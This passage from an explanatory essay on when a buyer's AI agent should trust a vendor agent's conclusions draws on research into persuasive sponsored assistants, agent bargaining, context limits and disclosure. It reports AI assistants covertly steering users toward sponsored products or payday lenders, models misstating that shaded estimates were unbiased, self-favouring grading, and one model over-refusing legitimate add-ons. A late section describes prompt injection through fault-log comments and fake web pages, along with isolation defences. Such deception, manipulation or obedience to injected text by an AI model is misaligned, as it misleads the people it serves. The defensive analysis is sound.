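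People often follow such advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, and 22.4% of them chose one, which is close to chance. Others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, and when it was instructed to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored title.

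Conversation alone made little difference. An assistant that listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally had a rate of 26.8%, not significantly higher than the search page's. The order of a list therefore seems much less dangerous than how the assistant describes the titles. Warning participants and labelling the sponsored titles lowered the persuasive assistant's rate only to 55.5%, which wasn't a significant drop. When the assistant had instructions to hide what it was doing, the rate was 40.7%, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

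These participants had little at stake, since the book was free and the sponsored titles were no worse than the rest. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, only 30% to 39% of participants kept the book, depending on how they had chosen it, and these differences weren't statistically significant. A purchasing agent with a written specification should be harder to persuade, though it can still be persuaded.

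*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested model readers with simulated travellers. A small Qwen model that knew the commissions wrote a sales message about a travel package. A second model read it and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how far to trust it, and how risky and urgent the choice was. A fixed formula combining these ratings with the package's value and price determined whether the traveller accepted. Each traveller also received a plain factual description of the package.

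With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader, travellers accepted the package 7.69 percentage points more often after the sales message, a net difference of 11 cases in 143. With a Llama model as the reader, the difference was 3.50 points. Liu chose cases near the threshold between accepting and refusing, where a small influence can change the decision, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary bookings. Designers can use the same method for other kinds of purchases by running the buyer's agent on vendors' full replies, then on only the facts in them, and counting how often the decision changes.

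### Asking for a table first

The user can counter much of this steering with one sentence. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. It added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the operator's instructions unchanged. The table gives the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

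| Added request | Ten open models | gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

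The table request worked best, but it also included an instruction on how to choose. That instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4% on the open models, and Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing "recommend a flight" with a criterion that leaves no room for preference. The flights were comparable, so price was a sensible criterion. For sensors, the buyer would need a more detailed rule, such as the lowest cost over five years among sensors that drift less than half a degree.

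Maier and colleagues used three language models to classify the same 1,000 replies. The baseline rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model, but the rate after the table request was below 2% with all three. The user's request was also more effective than an instruction from the operator. With gpt-4o, a system prompt instruction to serve only the customer reduced the rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's table request reduced it to zero.

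A comparison table is still not raw data, because the same steered model writes it. The model chooses which products and properties to include and fills in the cells. In the experiment, it had only two flights to list and had been given their prices. A manufacturer's agent comparing sensors could leave out a discontinued model with a better record, include a column for sensors that went dead but none for drift, or copy its figures from a marketing sheet. The buyer's agent can check a price against the order form, but it needs the underlying records to check a failure rate.

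Even so, the request replaces advice with separate statements that can each be true or false. Wu and colleagues found that models steered choices heavily through recommendations and omissions, but not through false flight details. A buyer that names the columns itself leaves less room for omission.

The remaining failure concerned payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Wu and colleagues had a user in financial distress ask for advice while the system prompt encouraged the assistant to promote such lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, but every other model tested in this scenario did at least 60% of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, the ten open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models did in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search, which occasionally counts a warning against the lenders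 as a promotion.

Maier and colleagues tried their four requests only on flights, so nobody knows how many of these 1,158 replies a table would have changed. They argue that only the model's safety training would protect this user, not comparison. A neutral table of payday lenders would show which one is cheapest, but the user may need to avoid all of them. Similarly, a table of one manufacturer's sensors can't show that the buyer should repair its old sensors instead.

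### Sellers that knew more and earned less

Bargaining experiments suggest that models may be poor at exploiting what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. Each side had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would take. In one condition, the seller knew both limits, while the buyer knew only its own and a range containing the seller's. In theory, the better-informed side should capture most of the gain from trade.

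The opposite happened with all five models, and the uninformed buyer got between 58% and 70% of the gain. The sellers did try to mislead, averaging between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness), where 1 means misleading but technically true. But they then made soft offers and conceded too much, while the buyers, who didn't know the seller's real limit, opened with very low bids and raised them from there.

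This is only partly reassuring for someone who buys sensors, because the buyers in the experiment knew exactly what the rice was worth to them. A buyer that doesn't know how often a sensor fails can't tell when it is overpaying, and bargaining hard over the price won't help it find out.

Training can also remove the weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, without rewarding deception. The trained sellers got higher prices, and their honesty scores fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. A company that sells through an agent has a reason to train it for profit.

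Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the level of demand. The outcomes depended heavily on the model. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The buyer had the same kind of private information each time, so the differences came from how the models bargained. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

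None of these experiments includes the restraints that sellers ordinarily face. Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied single bargains that the agents didn't remember afterwards. A manufacturer that hopes to supply the same warehouses for ten years loses more if it is caught exaggerating than a trader who will never return. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about booking sites, which need customers to come back.

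A manufacturer's reputation suffers only if the buyer discovers the problem. Buyers can easily notice dead sensors, but not a slow drift. If the manufacturer's figure was an average over all customers, the buyer may never learn whether the figure was wrong or the buyer's warehouses were unusual. Salvi and colleagues' participants mostly failed to notice steering that had happened minutes earlier.

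Legal liability is strongest for specific statements. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, a case that Wu and colleagues cite as a warning to companies. A vendor would be much harder to hold to "our sensors are reliable" than to "at most 2% of units drift by two degrees within a year". A buyer that asks for a specific figure like this, and puts it in the contract, gives the vendor a reason to get it right. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often the buyer checks.

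Competition helps if buyers can compare products. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to limit how much sponsored assistants can overcharge, as they did for airfares. Failure rates are harder to compare than prices if each manufacturer defines failure differently. If all the manufacturers leave drift out of their figures, competition won't correct the omission.

### Shaded answers without a commercial instruction

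An agent's answer can be biased even if its operator never asked for bias. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, changed one detail that shouldn't affect the answer to a question and measured whether the answer changed. In one test, a user asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, which made the model, than when it was in OpenAI. The Claude models' answers in this test often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimates.

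GPT models showed no such preference in this test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies. They also describe many of the effects as small.

Moral preferences had a similar effect. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that favored the good cause. Claude models often revised their figure repeatedly until it sent the donation to the good cause, while stating that the answer was unbiased. Qwen models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause.

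In another test, which resembles a purchasing decision, coding agents graded a file of answers labeled with the names of different models, although one model had written them all. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled as an older Claude model's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Raw data doesn't protect a buyer from this kind of bias, because the buyer's own agent has to interpret the data.

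*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found a bias toward the person an agent reports to. Eight models, mostly small or older ones, advised a fictional company on how much of a research or marketing budget to cut. A cut would raise current earnings, and the documents mentioned that the chief executive's bonus depended on an earnings target. All the models had instructions to be objective.

When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by an average of 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to an outside auditor and 3.5% for those that reported to the board. The gap is modest, and the difference between the chief executive and the auditor alone isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Five of the eight models shifted clearly. A follow-up gives clearer evidence. With the models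 still reporting to the chief executive, the increase was 12.2% when the bonus belonged to the chief executive and 4.2% when it belonged to another manager.

A subagent from the buyer's own company can also give a slanted answer. If it reports to a manager whose bonus depends on cutting this year's spending, it may favour the cheap sensor, even though nobody at the manufacturer has influenced it.

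### What patient records changed in Study 329

In one well-documented case from medicine, outsiders obtained the records behind an interested party's conclusion. Between 1994 and 1998, the drug company SmithKline Beecham ran a trial, Study 329, in which 275 adolescents with major depression received the antidepressant paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 journal article on the trial concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents" (quoted by 1boringoldman in *study 329 vi*). According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company had ghostwritten the article from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's final report.

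*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial's data and reversed both parts of the conclusion. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo. The differences were neither statistically nor clinically significant, and neither drug beat the placebo on any other outcome specified in the trial's plan. Harms did increase, however, with more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the paroxetine group and more heart problems in the imipramine group.

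The two parts of the correction required different evidence. Someone with the scores and the trial's plan could have found that the drug didn't work as claimed. The suicidal behaviour was harder to find, because in the original analysis the company had recorded some of it under milder names, such as "mood lability". *Sharing Individual Participant Data* explains that the reanalysts had the original case report forms for 34% of the participants and used them to reclassify events.

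A neutral table of side effects would have repeated the company's categories, and every cell could have been accurate. A manufacturer's log could hide failed sensors in the same way, with drifting units listed under "recalibrated" and dead ones under "customer handling". To find them, the buyer needs the technician's notes for at least a sample of the units.

The reanalysts had interests too. Two of the seven disclosed that they had worked as experts in legal cases against the manufacturer, which had become GlaxoSmithKline. The team also published detailed data tables and their code, so others could check their classifications. Fourteen years passed between the two articles, which shows how long a correction can take when the sponsor controls the records. The case can't show how often sponsors' conclusions are wrong, since people sought out this trial because they already distrusted it.

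### Rating the sender's interest

The buyer usually can't measure a vendor's bias directly, but it can look for signs before deciding how much to rely on an answer.

| What to look at | Less steering likely | More steering likely |
|---|---|---|
| How the operator earns money | The same fee whatever the answer | Income only if the buyer orders |
| What the buyer will find out | Faults appear before the next order | The true rate never becomes clear |
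| Who pays for a wrong answer | The operator, under a warranty or contract | The buyer |
| How specific the answer is | A figure with a definition and a period | Praise or a bare recommendation |
| Unwelcome facts | The agent volunteers some | The agent mentions none |

The first sign deserves the most weight because it also indicates the direction of the likely error. A manufacturer's agent will tend to understate a sensor's failure rate. If the buyer's limit is 5%, an answer of 6% is therefore enough to reject the sensor, but an answer of 2% needs support. If the figures came from a competitor's agent, which would tend to overstate the rate, the 2% would be enough to accept the sensor and the 6% would need support.

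An answer that doesn't mention a commission isn't evidence that there is none, because the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment often didn't mention theirs. The size of the commission is also a poor guide to how hard a model will push the sponsored option. Maier and colleagues varied it from 1% to 20% of the ticket price with gpt-3.5-turbo, and the share of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed that share by about 80 points. gpt-3.5-turbo mostly responded to what the customer could afford, unlike the sender in Sobel and Crawford's model, which responds to its own incentives.

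A direct test is to ask for the same fact in two situations where the manufacturer benefits from opposite answers. The warehouse company's agent can ask for the sensors' yearly failure rate at minus 25 degrees while comparing suppliers, and again when deciding how many spares to stock. The manufacturer gains from a low figure the first time and a high figure the second. If its agent answers 2% and then 5% for the same model and period, the buyer should ask for the records.

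## Judging whether the asking agent can use the raw data

The buyer's agent gains from the manufacturer's records only if it can use them. The strongest reason to accept a conclusion instead is that the manufacturer's agent can often use records that the buyer's agent can't. Reading a long log takes money and time, language models make more mistakes when similar records fill their input, and often only the manufacturer's staff know what the entries mean. If the manufacturer has little reason to mislead, its conclusion may be a better source than its raw data.

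### What reading costs

A language model keeps nothing between calls. An agent works by calling the model again and again, and each time the software around the model sends the whole *context*: the instructions, the earlier messages and everything that tools have returned. Providers charge by the token, with a discount for text they have kept from an earlier call. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one call as

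C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O,

where R is the number of tokens the provider has already stored, W the new tokens it stores, U the new tokens it doesn't store and O the tokens the model writes. Each p is the price of that kind of token.

At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, loading and storing 100,000 tokens of fault records costs 55 cents, and sending them again with each later call costs 2.2 cents. After 25 more calls, re-reading the records has cost as much as loading them. Park and colleagues found that re-reading made up as much as 73% of the total cost in long sessions. If another agent sends only its conclusion, such as "2% per year", it adds almost nothing to the cost.

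Agents also load a lot of data they don't seem to need. In the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues analysed, the agents later used 27% of the tokens that tools returned, and they used no part of 36% of the outputs. The researchers counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a number or a file path. This method probably undercounts use, because an agent that reads 500 rows and concludes that none of them shows a drift has used every row without repeating any.

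Sometimes an agent receives raw data by accident. In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), a software engineer describes how a routine status check copied a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main agent's context. Every later call then included that transcript.

Long contexts also make a model slower and more expensive to run. A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in at once. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured three open models on rented hardware and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. On a desktop machine, several models took about twice as long per token at the longest contexts.

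For an order of several thousand sensors, the cost of reading the raw data should not decide the matter, because a few dollars of tokens is far less than the cost of a bad order. The cost matters more to an agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day. The data can also be too large to read at all. A log of two million rows at 30 tokens a row is 60 million tokens, while the largest context windows that Belcak and colleagues list hold about one million.

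Hiding old records from a model can cost less than having a model summarise them, because a summary requires an extra model call. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared coding agents that kept all raw tool output, had a model summarise it, or hid old output from the model. Hiding it was cheapest in four of five set-ups.

### Accuracy as the context fills

Researchers disagree about why models do worse with long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the decline to length itself. In its tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information.

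Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for the task of finding a fact. One of the earlier experiments hid the added text from the model but left a gap of the same length. When Liu repeated this with a small Qwen model and a gap of about 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points. Accuracy didn't fall when the model could see the same text. The gap itself may therefore have caused the drop, because training doesn't include such gaps.

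Liu's models did worse when the surrounding text resembled the answer. The model had to find a sentence giving the secret code of something, such as the river. It succeeded at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was random words or numbers, but only 11% to 21% of the time when it was sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. In the shorter texts where Liu could test the two kinds of sentence separately, similar sentences about other things did little harm, while a single contradictory sentence greatly increased the error.

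Liu's main test used one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so its numbers don't apply to leading models. Length alone also sometimes hurt performance, as when padding exam questions with about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the small Qwen model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%.

A fault log contains a lot of text that can mislead an agent, because its rows share one format and a single serial number may appear as "drift" in March, "recalibrated" in April and "no fault found" in May.

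Counting is harder for models than finding one row. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions that required combining many items in a long document. The model's accuracy began to fall at around 40,000 tokens, although its context window could hold a million.

In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared how well models made decisions when they read records and when they received a figure computed from them. In each task, the model chose between two actions based on a count, such as whether more than 100 different users had reported an error. In the 94 tasks whose records fitted into the context, the best reading method scored 57.4% with a Qwen model and 79.8% with a Gemma model, compared with about 50% for guessing. When a separate program supplied an estimate of the count, the same models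 scored 96.8% and 100%.

This is the clearest measured case for a conclusion over raw records, but it holds only if the figure is right. When Song and colleagues supplied wrong figures that reversed the correct choice, Qwen followed them in 92.8% of tasks and Gemma in every task. An honest "2%" would thus serve the buyer's agent better than a log it has to count by eye, but the agent would probably believe a dishonest figure just as readily.

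Giving a model more raw output doesn't reliably help. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents answered questions about the output of a chemistry simulator. On the 37 questions with the longest outputs, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.5% and GPT-5.1's rose from 35.1% to 43.2% after a fivefold increase in the limit on raw text. Those changes amount to two and three questions, so they are probably due to chance. The higher limit did increase GPT-5.4's input, from about 155,000 to 410,000 tokens per question.

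### What the column names leave out

An agent can read every row correctly and still misunderstand the log. Suppose the manufacturer shipped 100,000 sensors and 2,000 of them, or 2%, failed within a year. The log also lists 4,000 units that engineers destroyed in stress tests, recorded under site code 999. An agent that doesn't know what 999 means counts 6,000 failures among 104,000 units, or 5.8%. If the buyer's limit is 5%, the agent wrongly rejects the sensor. Any engineer at the manufacturer could have explained the code, and the manufacturer's agent may have instructions that cover it.

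Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, measured how much such knowledge matters. They gave three leading models one attempt at each of 100 questions about a retail company's database. With only the *schema*, the list of tables and columns, the models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly. With a four-kilobyte description of the data as well, they answered 67.7% to 68.7% correctly. The models didn't differ significantly from one another in either condition, so the description mattered more than the choice of model.

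The description covered things an experienced analyst knows from memory: which table to use for which question, how to calculate each measure, how the tables connect, how missing values are marked, and what an ambiguous word means by default. A similar description of a fault log would explain what site code 999 means and whether a "closed" ticket means that the sensor was repaired or that the claim was refused.

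Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for this purpose, but they also cite BIRD, an academic benchmark. On BIRD, giving GPT-4 a sentence of background for each question raised its accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9%. Human experts improved by almost the same amount, from 72.4% to 93.0%, so more capable models will still need background.

Software can enforce such definitions as well as describe them. This software is usually called a *semantic layer*, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formal mapping between business concepts and database tables. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites a test by dbt, another company that sells one. Models scored 72.7% through dbt's layer and 64.5% when they queried the database directly. The layer handled only the questions it had been set up for. According to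 Rumiantsau and Fokeev, failures with dbt's layer were typically refusals, while failures with direct queries were typically wrong numbers stated with confidence.

A refusal is the safer failure, but it can stop the buyer from learning what it most needs to know. If the manufacturer's layer defines "returned unit" but not "drift", the buyer can learn about drift only from the records.

Missing local knowledge is therefore a weaker reason to accept a conclusion than it first seems, because the manufacturer can send a description along with the log. It is still some reason, since the three models got almost a third of the questions wrong even with the description. A description can also bias the buyer's own count in the vendor's favor, for instance if it doesn't class recalibrated units as failed.

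### Letting a program read the log

The agent can use a log without reading all of it. It can look at a few sample rows, write and run a short program that filters or counts the rest, and read only the result. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that sees only five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. This approach requires a secure place to run model-written code.

Whether a model handles raw data better with a program or by reading it depends on the question. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about long structured replies from web services, such as hotel listings and seat maps. Every model did better with a program when it had to filter or combine entries, but ten of the 15 did better by reading when they had to look up a single value.

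When GPT-4o switched from reading the data to writing programs, 40% of its answers to questions that combined entries changed from wrong to right, and 2% changed from right to wrong. On single look-ups, 1% changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. The strongest models in that test are now old, and newer ones may do better on both kinds of question. Song and colleagues had their Qwen and Gemma models write programs for 1,200 counting tasks, and both scored 100%. But the records were neatly labelled, and a real fault log may be much messier.

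Some models still write programs that don't run. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 14 models called tools by writing a program and by making the usual structured requests. Eleven did at least as well with a program, but GPT-4o's score fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, largely because it wrote line breaks incorrectly. The tools returned no real data, so the test measured only whether models could write the calls.

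Filtering with code also helps with web pages. Anthropic's *Aumentare la precisione e l'efficacia delle ricerche sul web* (2026), a vendor's report on its own product, says that Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.6% of hard-to-find facts when it could filter search results with code, compared with 45.3% when it read them raw. Filtering reduced input by an average of 24% across two models and two benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 cost more to run with it.

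Belcak and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the agent searches long documents with ordinary file commands and opens only the parts it wants. Compared with putting the whole input into the context, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40.0 points across seven benchmarks, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. The estimated cost fell by a factor of at least four. Some of the inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's context window, which may explain part of its largest gains.

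If a buyer has a capable agent and a clearly defined count, the size of the log is no longer a good reason to take the vendor's figure. The agent can count two million rows with a page of code, which avoids the error one of Chu and Shen's models made when it misread a large table.

### What a program leaves unread

A program finds only what its author thought to look for. If the agent counts the rows marked "FAIL", it will miss every drifting sensor listed under "recalibrated", and the result won't show that it missed them. The agent should therefore look at real rows before it writes the program. In Kate and colleagues' test, models wrote the best programs when they could see the full reply, and a shortened reply was better than none. The schema alone didn't show, for instance, that each price was text beginning with "USD".

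Technicians' notes are harder to use, because counting words doesn't establish what a note means. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps a long input outside the model's context and uses a program to pass pieces of it to further model calls. The method helped most on tasks where much of the input mattered, and it slowed the loss of accuracy as the input grew. This way, the buyer's agent could have a model classify each of 2,000 notes separately and then count the classifications. That would take 2,000 short model calls, and any classification errors would carry over into the count.

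An agent may also fail to open a file it has. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents run a chemistry simulator and answer 158 multiple-choice questions. When the simulator's report arrived as a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually took the answer from a second file they had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. They then often cut off digits instead of rounding. In one case, the correct answer was 2.751, the second file gave 2.75065, and the agent chose 2.750.

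To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after it had run the simulation, then continued from that point with the report either provided as a file or placed directly in the model's context. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs and showed no clear loss.

Telling the GPT models to round correctly didn't help. Telling them that the report was the authoritative source helped because it got them to open it, and they answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. A designer can likewise tell an agent that a fault log is the authoritative source, and can check which files the agent opened before it answered.

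The software around the model can lose records too. Sehgal (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found that a fault-diagnosis agent's software had shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results to a fixed length before the model saw them, even though the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. In one replayed case, this removed all 128 records that contained the evidence of the fault. Sehgal leaves open whether the cuts lowered the agent's accuracy. For the buyer, a log sorted by date and cut after the first thousand rows would contain nothing about last winter.

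### Fifty good records out of 2,000

Records can mislead an agent even if they are genuine and it reads all the ones it receives. Suppose the manufacturer has the histories of 2,000 sensors, 120 of which failed within a year. That 6% failure rate is above the buyer's limit of 5%. The manufacturer's agent sends 50 histories, none of which shows a fault. The buyer's program processes them correctly and calculates a failure rate of zero.

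The manufacturer's agent chose the 50 histories, so they show only that at least 50 of the 2,000 sensors survived, which would be true even if the other 1,950 had failed. If the histories had been drawn at random, they would be useful evidence, because a batch with 120 failures would produce 50 clean histories only about 4% of the time. The buyer would have been better off with an honest report of the 6% failure rate and no records.

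In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that a seller should find it hard to profit from such a selection. The sellers they studied can withhold evidence but, unlike the sender in the cheap-talk model, can't give false evidence.

Let θ again be how well the sensors suit cold warehouses, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The manufacturer has test results that establish θ, and it wants the buyer to think as highly of the sensors as possible. Suppose that only manufacturers with results above 0.5 publish them. The buyer then knows that a silent manufacturer's result is below 0.5, and estimates it at 0.25. A manufacturer with a result of 0.4 does better by publishing. Once every manufacturer above 0.25 publishes, the buyer's estimate for the silent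 ones falls to 0.125, so those just below 0.25 publish as well. This continues until only the worst manufacturer has nothing to gain by publishing. The buyer learns the truth in every case because it treats silence as bad news.

The same reasoning applies to the 50 histories. A buyer that knows the other 1,950 exist can assume the worst about them until it sees them. A manufacturer whose true rate is 6% would rather release everything than have the buyer suspect a far higher rate.

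The argument requires that publishing costs nothing, that the buyer can check what it receives, and that the buyer knows the manufacturer has the results. Ronald Dye removed the last condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some manufacturers never ran the tests, a manufacturer with bad results can stay silent, and the buyer can't tell whether it ran them.

Let p be the probability that the manufacturer has results, and suppose it publishes only those above some cut-off t. The buyer meets silence in two cases. With probability 1 − p there are no results, and θ is 0.5 on average. With probability pt the manufacturer is hiding a result below t, and θ is t/2 on average. A manufacturer whose result is exactly t must be equally well off either way, so t has to equal the buyer's estimate after silence:

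t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

The solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If the buyer is 75% sure that results exist, t is 1/3, so the manufacturer hides any result in the bottom third of the range. If the buyer is 99% sure, the manufacturer still hides results below 0.09, and it hides nothing only when the buyer is 100% sure. The buyer's doubt also hurts an honest manufacturer that never ran the tests. At 75%, the buyer rates its sensors at 1/3, although their average quality is 1/2.

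Knowing the total number of records is therefore valuable. If the buyer's agent doesn't know whether the manufacturer has 50 histories or 2,000, it can't rule out that the 50 clean ones are all there are. An agent that only counts failures in the rows it received will also miss the inference that Grossman and Milgrom describe, because the missing 1,950 don't appear in its data. The designer has to make the agent compare the number of records it received with the number that should exist.

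### Text that aims to influence the agent

If the buyer's agent also gathers evidence from the web, some of the pages may be fake. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The study placed fake pages promoting a particular product or service among real search results and measured how often the agent's answer recommended it. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The type of manipulation affected the rate about as much as the model did.

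| Manipulation | Average success over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent, hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| False claims, hidden in a page | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search preview only | 1.2% |
| One page that imitates an official source | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An official-looking page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

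Agreement between pages persuaded the models because they treated it as independent evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash, one false page of the fifth type succeeded 39% of the time, two different ones 55% and three 77%. Showing several copies of one official-looking page had hardly any effect. These rates apply only when the attacker's pages are already in the search results, so they overstate the risk of an ordinary search.

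A general warning to examine and cross-check sources helped only partly, reducing Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 31.4% to 24.6%. Too much suspicion also causes errors. Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. Even with no false pages present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the program or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini made no such mistake, but when false pages were present, it recommended installing an invented add-on in all ten cases.

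For the sensors, a test report, a trade article and a customer's forum post may all come from the manufacturer's marketing department. They would then count as one source, like the two resellers who relied on the same data sheet.

Raw text may also contain instructions for the agent that reads it, an attack known as *prompt injection*. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the manufacturer's records as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. A customer could write a comment in the fault log telling any AI reader to approve the product. The manufacturer may not know the comment is there, because anyone who can file a complaint can write in that field.

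A designer can limit the harm by having a separate model read the comments. This model has no access to the buyer's budget, private files or ordering system, and it may return only a value from a fixed list, such as "dead", "drifting" or "no fault". The purchasing agent receives that value, not the comments. An injected instruction then can't place an order or reveal the buyer's price limit, because the model that reads it can't do either. A program that prints only counts gives similar protection, as long as the agent doesn't also read the comments.

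Even with isolation, the returned values may be false. An injected instruction may still lead the reader to label a dead sensor "no fault", and so may a false claim alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, false claims worked much more often than hidden instructions. But that experiment measured recommendations, so it provides little evidence of how often an injected instruction would make an agent spend money or disclose a secret.

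A summary doesn't remove the risk either, because the model that writes it has to read the raw text. That model may copy an instruction from the text into the summary, or follow one and leave out the failures. The purchasing agent then receives the summary as its own subagent's work, without the strange comment that might have alerted it. A conclusion from the vendor's agent carries the same risk, since it is also text from outside the buyer's control. The buyer can reduce that risk by accepting only a number, a time period and a choice from its own list of failure definitions, which leaves almost no room for an instruction.

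## Counting the handoffs between the evidence and the answer

A failure rate often reaches the buyer through several agents. At the manufacturer, one agent might count the failures in the log and a second might turn the count into a reply for customers. At the warehouse company, a subagent might condense the replies of six suppliers into a page for the purchasing agent. That makes three handoffs between the log and the order, and each can lose or distort information.

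### The compounding formula

If each handoff keeps a share r of what matters, then n handoffs keep

r × r × ... × r = rⁿ.

At r = 90%, one handoff keeps 90%, three keep 73% and five keep 59%. At r = 99%, five still keep 95%.

The formula assumes that each handoff loses the same share of the information it receives, regardless of what earlier handoffs lost, and that no agent restores lost information. Neither assumption always holds.

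Suppose nine tenths of the facts in a reply are prominent enough that every agent keeps them, and the rest are qualifications that every agent drops. The first handoff then loses 10% and the later ones lose nothing, so five handoffs keep 90%, not 59%. The buyer may still suffer, because "tested at room temperature" is probably among the facts dropped.

Agents can also correct each other. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent which receives a wrong answer may repeat it or fix it, and that an agent which receives a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. Suppose each handoff spoils 10% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones. An answer that starts out right is then still right after n handoffs with probability

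0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6ⁿ.

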